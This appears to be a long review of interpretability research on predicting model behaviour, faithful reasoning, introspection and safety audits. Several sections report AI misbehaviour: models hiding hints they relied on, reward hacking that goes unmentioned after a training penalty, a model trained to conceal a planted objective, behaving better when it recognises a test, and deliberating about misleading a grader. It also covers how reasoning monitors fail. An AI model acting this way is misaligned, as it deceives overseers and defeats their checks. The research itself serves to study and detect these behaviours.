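They repeated the study with 79 language models that turned statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", these are the same verb. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", they differ, and moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Of the 59 models with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences, 76 per cent mostly followed the main-clause rule. The rate for the other 20 models, calculated from the reported figures, was about 40 per cent, so the head is useful but far from conclusive evidence of which rule a model will follow.

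### A good sign that works against the rule

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads help a model check nesting. They made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which removed the hierarchical pattern and left everything else in place. Some models then rejected fewer of the badly nested strings, as one would expect if the heads helped, but others rejected more.

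The difference depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attended to positions where the total was negative, and models with these heads got worse without the pattern. Sign-matching heads attended to those positions only when the string's final total was negative, and otherwise attended to positions where the total was not negative. Models with sign-matching heads got better at rejecting bad strings without the pattern. Both types predicted the nesting rule about equally well, although sign-matching heads suppressed it.

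This is less strange than it sounds. Fire engines outside a building are a good sign of a fire, but sending them away doesn't put it out. Suppose that a model rejects a string when this score is above zero:

score = 3 (from parts that check nesting) − 1 (from a sign-matching head) = 2

If sign-matching heads develop only in models that have learned to track nesting, finding one is a good reason to expect a positive score, even though removing it raises the score to 3. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. A malfunction would make sense, because every training string that ended with a total of zero was properly nested, so training never penalised a head for attending to the good positions in such a string.

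The same experiment shows that ablating attention heads on familiar data, a common way to test whether they matter, can underestimate their importance. Spreading the heads' attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it often changed behaviour on new strings a great deal. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

Nobody knows how common suppressing heads are. In the question-forming models, ablating the heads barely changed behaviour on new sentences. Li and colleagues describe the bracket result as a "proof of existence" rather than a general rule.

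### Predicting whether an answer is right

Li's forecasts depend on comparing many models that learned the same task, but the developer of a large model usually has only one. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues worked mainly with one model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct.

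Huang and colleagues began with mechanisms that researchers had already identified on familiar prompts. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model appears to compute whether the right name came first or second, and they used distributed alignment search to find where it stores this position. They then had two ways to judge the model's answer to a new prompt.

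In counterfactual simulation, they copy the stored position from the new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model answered the new prompt with the first name, the copied position should make it choose the first name in the familiar prompts too. The score is the share of prompts in which it does:

score = predicted answers / prompts tried

A score near 1 suggests that the usual mechanism produced the answer, so the answer is probably right. A low score suggests that something else produced it.

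Value probing takes less computation. A probe is trained on familiar prompts to read the stored value, and the probability it assigns to the likelier value on the new prompt becomes the score. A probability of 0.98 for "first" gives a score of 0.98, while a split of 0.55 and 0.45 between the two values gives a score of 0.55 and means the mechanism's state is unclear.

The comparison methods were the model's own confidence in its answer and probes trained to predict correctness from activations, without regard to what those activations do. There were five tasks and two changes to each. The figures below show how often a method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in half of the ten cases:

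| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Probe on last token of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices, different currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Completing names, different language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

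Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing usually did worse.

The price task shows why the usual tests can mislead. On familiar questions in dollars, the probe on the last token scored 0.96, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.91. Changing the currency symbol lowered the model's accuracy only from 96 to 91 per cent, but the probe's score fell to 0.63. A probe trained on the activations that store the mechanism's variables fell to 0.69, so probing the right activations was not enough. Checking whether the stored value still had its usual effect worked much better.

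The advantage was smallest where researchers knew least about the mechanism. Exam questions on law and algebra have little in common except their multiple-choice format, and on familiar ones the model's confidence predicted its behaviour slightly better than counterfactual simulation did. None of the ten changes altered the task. The study therefore supports predictions about a known mechanism under a specified change, which is useful but much narrower than predicting what a model will do in general.

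Huang's results may also help when several explanations pass the same test. Signals in some early layers did well when swapped between prompts but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly. If two proposed mechanisms are otherwise equally good, researchers could prefer the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

Researchers can also use an explanation to find a new input that should make the model fail. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues examined attention patterns in a counting task, worked out how those patterns could go wrong, and built the equivalent of a visual illusion for the model. A successful prediction is strong evidence for the explanation, since few people would have thought of the input without it.

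### A competition on olympiad mathematics

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, applies the same question to harder problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions.

Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. They can also rename variables, add irrelevant information or introduce typing errors. In one example, rewording a geometry problem lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 100 to 60 per cent. In another, typing errors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 per cent. The organisers chose these examples to show that such changes can lower success rates, so the examples don't indicate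 how often models fail. The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and to test at least eight models.

In early trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last token of the problem predicted robustness with 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69 per cent. Both figures are uncertain, with standard deviations of 7.5 and 10 points.

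The rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and other outward signs as well as activations. This is sensible for a practical tool, but an entry can win without explaining anything about how the model solves problems. To support a claim about mechanisms, an entry would have to beat the best method that uses only outward signs. The organisers scheduled the final results for 1 December 2026.

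### Do neuron descriptions cover rare text?

The success of neuron descriptions in late 2026 revived the worry about datasets. testingthewaters argues that people want interpretability mainly because models do unexpected things in unexpected situations, so the texts behind Goodfire's results matter as much as the accuracy figures. The post lists five kinds of text to try:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
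- gibberish
- rare tokens and phrases known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does. This is a good baseline that is easy to overlook. If a prompt asks for a poem about Colorado, a reader can predict that the model will write about Colorado without examining any neurons.

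The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that the descriptions fail. But even a collection of 10 billion tokens can miss a rare kind of phrase, just as a behavioural test can miss a rare kind of prompt, and people who write jailbreaks look for such phrases.

In mixture-of-experts models, as inneratom-ai pointed out, the router sorts tokens among the experts. Each neuron therefore receives only a narrow range of tokens, and a description based on them might fail if unusual text were routed differently.

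Tigges and colleagues have a partial answer, since a model used their descriptions to write new text that was strongly activating. However, such text tests only the triggers that a description mentions, and the worry is about those it omits.

Shone and Dunlap say one reason researchers gave up on neurons is that their explanations change from one dataset to another. The best reply is to describe what a neuron does to the output instead of what activates it. A neuron's contribution always lies along the same direction, so a description of that direction can't become wrong when the dataset changes. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argued similarly for neurons that promote a particular next token. It also drew its examples from at least two kinds of text, but acknowledged that a neuron's strongest activations might still all come from one kind, such as ordinary prose.

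Fine-tuned models provide some support for this reply. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, so labels from the original model can still be useful after its behaviour has changed. But predicting a model's response to a strange prompt still requires knowing what activates its neurons, and later layers could respond differently to the same neuron's addition to the residual stream when the rest of the stream is unusual.

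### A mechanism that familiar inputs don't reveal

Some of Li's smallest models show how a correct explanation can lead to a wrong prediction. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 classified the new strings by their first symbol, accepting those that began with an opening bracket and rejecting those that began with a closing bracket.

These models must have used a mechanism other than that rule to reach near-perfect accuracy on familiar strings, because the rule would have accepted about half of the invalid ones. An investigator might have found that mechanism, correctly described it as counting and forecast that the model would accept all the new strings. The forecast would have been wrong for about 55 per cent of them, even though the network had only 53,000 parameters.

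Li and colleagues think the first-symbol rule was left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. As evidence, they found that every one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up counting. Many of the models that learned to count had gone through a stage when their accuracy on new strings matched the first-symbol rule. Saved copies from earlier in training could therefore help investigators find mechanisms that the finished model rarely uses.

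Counterfactual simulation can indicate that the known mechanism did not produce an answer, even if nobody knows what did. But it needs the actual prompt and a task whose mechanism researchers understand, so it can't rule out bad behaviour on prompts that nobody has run. To do that, researchers would have to show that the model has no other mechanism that could take over, which nobody can yet do for a large model. For example, the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained is large enough to contain a leftover rule.

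## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

Asking a model how it reached an answer takes far less work than tracing its circuits, and the reply is in plain language. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought), explain an answer it has already given, or report on its internal state, for example whether it detects anything unusual.

Each of these accounts is faithful if it matches what the model computed, but researchers test them differently because they relate to that computation in different ways. Written reasoning can be part of the computation, because the model reads its own text before it answers. An explanation given afterwards can't have affected the answer, so it may be guesswork. A report on an internal state is reliable only if the model can detect that state.

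### Explaining a sum afterwards

The 2025 circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model gave a false explanation of how it did a simple sum. The model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got there, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

The attribution graph showed a different method, with two sets of features working in parallel. One set estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other set worked out the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated features for sums ending in 5. Together they leave only one good candidate:

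sums ending in 5: 85, 95, 105

distance from 92: 7, 3, 13

This method doesn't carry a 1. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the estimate can be off by as much as 4 and still identify the right one.

The researchers found the same last-digit feature active in text with no sums in it. In one journal citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The journal's year was its volume number plus 1959, so the answer was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature has the role shown in the graph.

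The model's explanation was partly right, since it does seem to have memorised what 6 and 9 add up to. But it learned to add by getting sums right, and it learned to explain addition from text by people who were taught to carry. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. We can't tell from one sum how often such explanations are false. They are probably more accurate when the model has written out its working and can reread it.

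### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Written reasoning can be false too. In the same study, when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that Claude did calculate it. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation, so it was apparently guessing.

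In a third case, the user added that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its written steps used the cosine to reach the answer, although it had actually worked backwards from the user's answer to get the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude changed its reasoning to reach the new number. On the square-root problem, it kept to the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

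Tracing circuits takes too long for large surveys, so most researchers plant a hint instead. They ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful account should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in this way in 2025. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) extends the test to 12 open-weight models and misleading hints, and reports on 10,506 cases in which the hint influenced the answer:

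| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, but the answer shown to the user mentioned it in only about 33 per cent, so anyone who reads only the answers would miss about two thirds of these cases. The gap varied widely between models and kinds of hint.

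These figures are rough, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. It may also switch to the suggested answer by chance, in which case it has nothing to admit. Even so, the test shows that a model writing that it is going to cheat is a strong reason to check its work, while the lack of such a statement is much weaker evidence that it didn't cheat.

### When the model has to write its steps down

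A model can adopt a suggested answer without any working, so the reasoning it writes before that answer can be anything. It has less freedom on harder problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. Attention gives it access to activations from earlier positions, but each layer can read only what lower layers computed there. To continue a chain of steps past the top layer, the model has to write tokens, which are fed back in at the bottom layer.

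Suppose a model can do three steps in a row per token, and a problem takes twelve steps, each depending on the one before. The model needs four passes through its layers. It therefore has to write at least three intermediate results before the answer, and a reader can look at them.

*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, and that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches more misbehaviour than one that sees only its actions. It describes frontier models as generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

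Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) points out that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks the model could do without writing anything, so the model might have been making up reasons for an answer it already had. The study intervened on the reasoning of four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families to check that their answers depended on it. Monitoring still sometimes failed at each of the three levels of necessity tested.

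A model could need to write out its reasoning, and do so accurately, yet still omit what decided its answer. Suppose an agent is choosing between suppliers and has to write out the arithmetic to compare their prices. It could do every sum correctly and never mention that it had decided to favour one of them, because that decision required no written working.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer (coverage). These checks can help spot reasoning that has turned into gibberish or shrunk to a few words. The paper distinguishes both from faithfulness. The reasoning in the cosine example could pass both checks without being faithful, because a reader could easily follow the steps from 0.8 to 4 and none would seem to be missing.

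### What training does to written reasoning

Developers can make written reasoning less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the main results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms to do with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The drop in hacking terms alone would have wrongly suggested that the model was cheating less. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

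If the 26 per cent is roughly the increase in hacks, then for every 100 at the start:

start: 100 hacks, of which 11 unmentioned

end: 126 hacks, of which 46 unmentioned

Unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less often.

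This is what one would expect from the incentives. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 30 per cent of the time, a hack always passes, and mentioning the hack costs 0.8 points:

honest attempt: 0.3

hack, mentioned: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

hack, unmentioned: 1

The penalty makes open cheating worse than honesty but leaves silent cheating as the best option. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

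A model's reasoning may become a less reliable account of what it is doing even if developers don't train the reasoning directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that a model writes its reasoning and its answers with many of the same weights, so training the answers to look good could change the reasoning too. Over repeated training runs, developers who read the reasoning to find hacks and fix the flaws they find will also gradually remove the hacks that models write about, so the remaining hacks will tend to be ones that models don't mention.

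A model may also get better at solving problems without writing anything. In the twelve-step example, a model that could do six steps per token would have to write one intermediate result instead of three. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies this ability and models' control over what appears in their reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to their architecture helped. Reinforcement learning could increase a model's control over what it wrote, as could training on text generated by other models.

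Neither ability shows that a model is hiding anything, since a model that could reason silently might still write everything down. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies, but expects that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This seems to be happening already. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, whose reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post's author thinks it very likely that within a year this kind of monitoring will no longer be adequate for what OpenAI now uses it for. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a broader report on how well oversight works today and what could weaken it.

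The trend isn't smooth. In October 2026, Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, could control its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output:

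information = uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after

Suppose a model refuses half of a set of borderline requests. Before reading the model's reasoning, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will refuse a given request. If the reasoning lets the observer predict correctly 90 per cent of the time, both when the model refuses and when it complies, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning carries about 0.53 bits of information about the decision. If the reasoning is the same whether the model refuses or complies, it carries no information about the decision.

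The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor. It also improved monitoring in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. Because the method doesn't use a monitor, it doesn't directly reward the model for fooling one.

A model's written reasoning can predict its answer without revealing where the answer came from. If a model takes answer C from a hint and writes only "I'll go with C", the reader knows which answer is coming but not that it came from the hint. Predicting the output is still very useful for stopping a harmful action before it happens.

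### Asking a model what it notices

A model's reports on its internal states are the hardest to check, because researchers usually don't know what the right report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) avoided this problem by putting a known concept into the model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

The researchers find a direction for a word such as "bread", much as the emotion study did for "desperate", then steer the model with it. Unlike in the emotion study, they also tell the model in the prompt that they may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.

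Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the tests, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best settings, with the injection about two thirds of the way through its layers. With no injection, the production versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would give none only about one time in twenty. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it named the concept, so it couldn't have detected the injection by reading its own reply.

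Lindsey tested two more mundane explanations. The first was that injecting a concept might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. But the same injections didn't increase the number of yeses to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The second was that the injection might make the model more likely to talk about bread, with "I detect a thought about bread" as the easiest way to do it. To test this, Lindsey used another version of the prompt, which told the model to discuss any concept of its choice if it had detected nothing. The success rate hardly changed, at 18 per cent of 50 trials.

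The result depends a lot on the prompt. When researchers asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Models that had only been pretrained gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall, so later training seems to matter.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote the reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. When the researchers added the "bread" direction to its activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as its own. Adding the direction afterwards, while the model was reading the question, had no similar effect. The model was apparently comparing the word with what it had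 been about to say, which means it has limited but real access to its own past states. It also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. A model can therefore give a report that depends on its internal state together with a false explanation like the one in the addition example.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they often named a wrong concept, such as "apple". "Apple" was also one of the most common false alarms from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests. On this account, the models have something closer to a general anomaly detector than a view of their own thoughts. That fits some of Lindsey's results, since random directions with no known meaning, when strong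 enough, also led to reports of an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials.

An alarm can be useful even if it often fails to go off, but its silence means little. Suppose someone injects a concept in half of all trials, and a model reports 20 per cent of the injections and never gives a false alarm. A report is then always right. After a denial, the chance that there was an injection is still:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

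The denial lowers the chance only from 50 to 44 per cent. A natural language autoencoder describes the model's activations from outside, so it does not depend on the model noticing anything, but its descriptions can also be false.

Noticing an injected concept is also very different from knowing the reasons for a decision. Injected directions are artificial and fairly strong, while the features that add 36 and 59 are part of the model's normal processing and don't stand out. Lindsey accepts that the experiments don't directly show that a model represents its own states as its own. The experiments also don't test whether models that are better at spotting injected concepts explain their answers more accurately, which would matter more to anyone who relies on those explanations.

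## Has interpretability made AI systems safer?

Interpretability has helped developers notice that a safety test had stopped working and trace some faults to their causes. It is much harder to say whether it has prevented serious harm, because nobody knows what the same models would have done if their developers hadn't used it. Researchers therefore measure its usefulness on smaller tasks, such as finding a flaw that someone has planted in a model. The fairest comparison is with methods that take less effort, such as questioning the model or searching its training data.

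### A model with a planted objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and others try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when those scores were mistaken. (A reward model is a network that scores a model's replies during reinforcement learning.)

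According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, its training began with invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

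Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective. Access clearly helped, but it's hard to say how much interpretability contributed, because the teams that could examine the weights could also read the training data.

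A later study by Bricken and colleagues strengthened this doubt. AI agents succeeded at the audit when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have been little more than a way to search the training data.

### Reading the objective from activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether an auditor could succeed without the training data. Their auditor was an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had no information about the earlier game. It could question the model and use a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose. The autoencoder started as a copy of the flawed model but was then trained only on general text. To succeed, the agent had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, which was that the model was knowingly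 exploiting errors in reward models.

Anthropic reports that agents won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with this tool and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

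A success rate of 12 to 15 per cent sounds low, but a developer can run an AI auditor many times. If each audit succeeds 13 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one of 20 audits succeeds = 1 − 0.87²⁰ = 94%

If each audit had a 3 per cent chance of finding a model's hidden objective, the chance that at least one of 20 independent audits would find it would be 46 per cent. Even with a success rate of 10 to 15 per cent, only two or three of the 20 reports would be right on average, and the developer would have to work out which ones to believe. The developer would also need to know how often such audits report a hidden objective in a model that has none, which these success rates don't measure.

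The choice of layer mattered too. The successful autoencoder used activations from just before the model's midpoint. Another was trained on activations from two thirds of the way through, and its descriptions often covered individual habits but never mentioned reward models.

When agents could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they did well without any interpretability tool, and the natural language autoencoder did not improve their results. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly looked there. The autoencoder helped those agents, so it is most useful when the data that would reveal the fault are missing or hard to find, which is probably the usual situation outside a game.

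Neurons can also help an auditor. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to look for hidden behaviours in the weights. Their test models had hidden triggers, emergent misalignment or traits acquired through subliminal learning. The comparison requires the original model, which a developer will have but an outside auditor may not.

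They also used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It is still useful because an investigator can choose neurons without labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of misbehaviour.

In another case study, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the models' lower scores on a test of that knowledge would have thought them safer than they were.

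### Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test

Alignment tests place a model in a simulated situation and check whether it misbehaves. They become misleading if the model recognises the simulation and behaves better because of it. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m when it takes a situation to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of tests:

measured rate = (1 − r) × m

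Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time in real use, but recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.5 per cent. A model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time and recognises half of the tests gets the same measured rate, although the first model is ten times as likely to misbehave in real use.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

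The method was simple. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts saying it was being tested and prompts saying it was talking to a real user. This is one of the clearest cases of interpretability improving a safety assessment, because the ordinary tests had given a falsely reassuring result.

The 8 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate in real use. It could be too low, because subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem and the model may still have recognised some tests. It could also be too high, because steering can disturb a model in unrelated ways. Even so, the result gave Anthropic good reason not to trust the figure of zero.

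### Suspicion that the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so in its writing. They used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations at 50 random tokens, and counted a response as showing awareness if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Another model did the grading and agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

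On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16 per cent of responses showed awareness by this measure, but Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, the figure was 26 per cent. Of 16 evaluations, ten had rates above 5 per cent, and in seven of those Claude never mentioned a suspicion.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the team checked whether the measure changed when it should:

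- Real use should produce less suspicion than tests. The rate was below 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on Claude's website. In a sample of 50 internal coding sessions it was 4 per cent, or two sessions, and both of those were about designing evaluations.
- Steering towards the representation of being tested should raise the rate, and steering away from it should lower it. Both happened on all six evaluations where the team tried it.
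- More realistic prompts should lower the rate. Claude rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The steering check is the weakest of these. The researchers added a direction associated with being tested and found that the descriptions then mentioned tests, which could happen even if that direction plays little part in the model's normal suspicions. The realistic prompts don't have this problem, because the researchers changed only the text that the model read.

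The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had an independent 0.35 per cent chance of mentioning a test, a sample of 50 would give a rate of 16 per cent, and a sample of 200 would give about 50 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. On the blackmail test, the measure clearly missed suspicions that Claude had written down.

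The results for Opus 4.6 also concern signs of suspicion, not misbehaviour. Claude might suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise. To find out whether its suspicions affect its behaviour, researchers have to suppress them and see what changes, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers outside the large companies can study test awareness too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines it in six open-weight models using three methods: a probe, steering along the probe's direction, and a judge that checks the models' writing for signs of awareness. Anyone can download these models and repeat the work, which isn't possible with Claude.

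### Tracing a fault to its source

Internal evidence has also helped developers fix ordinary faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" was probably not the cause, because the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

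The descriptions suggested that the model persistently treated the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. The descriptions helped the team decide what to look for, but didn't prove the explanation.

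Another fault involved a code-execution tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. An attribution graph supported the explanation that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and gave that answer more weight, rather than deliberately deceiving the user. Some descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not in the tokens leading up to it. The user still got a misleading report, but training the model to mention such discrepancies would be a better remedy than training it not to scheme.

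During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a method that its instructions had forbidden. The descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead the grader, although it wrote nothing about this.

The team studied a similar case in Opus 4.6, in which a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited a description to say even numbers would earn a penalty, and steered the model with the resulting change in activations, it gave odd numbers more often, so the descriptions had captured something that influenced the choice. But the effect was fragile, and it didn't seem to occur at all in the public version of the service.

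### When a plain probe is enough

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 it reported disappointing results on practical tasks. One task was detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, a classifier built from a few readable features generally did worse than a plain probe on the activations, though the team had expected it to do better.

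One reason may be that a sparse autoencoder leaves out part of the activation. Write x for the activation, x̂ for the reconstruction and e for the error, so that x = x̂ + e. A plain probe with weights w then computes:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

A plain probe can use any evidence of harmful intent in the last term, e, but a classifier that uses only the autoencoder's features can't. The probe can also learn the distinction directly from labelled examples, whereas the autoencoder's features come from training that didn't involve detecting harmful intent.

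Nanda, who leads the team, concludes that sparse autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and want ideas. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, probes and steering vectors work better. The audit results fit this conclusion fairly well, since the natural language autoencoder was most useful for suggesting a cause that the agent hadn't thought of.

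Probes also need very little compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, a probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in about 500 tokens, each of which takes roughly 8 billion multiplications, so describing one activation takes about a billion times as much compute as applying a probe to it.

This makes probes practical for monitoring models in everyday use. In early 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had added probes to public versions of Gemini to catch misuse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes similar efforts at Anthropic to monitor models' internals. The company is starting to base its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though its researchers don't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

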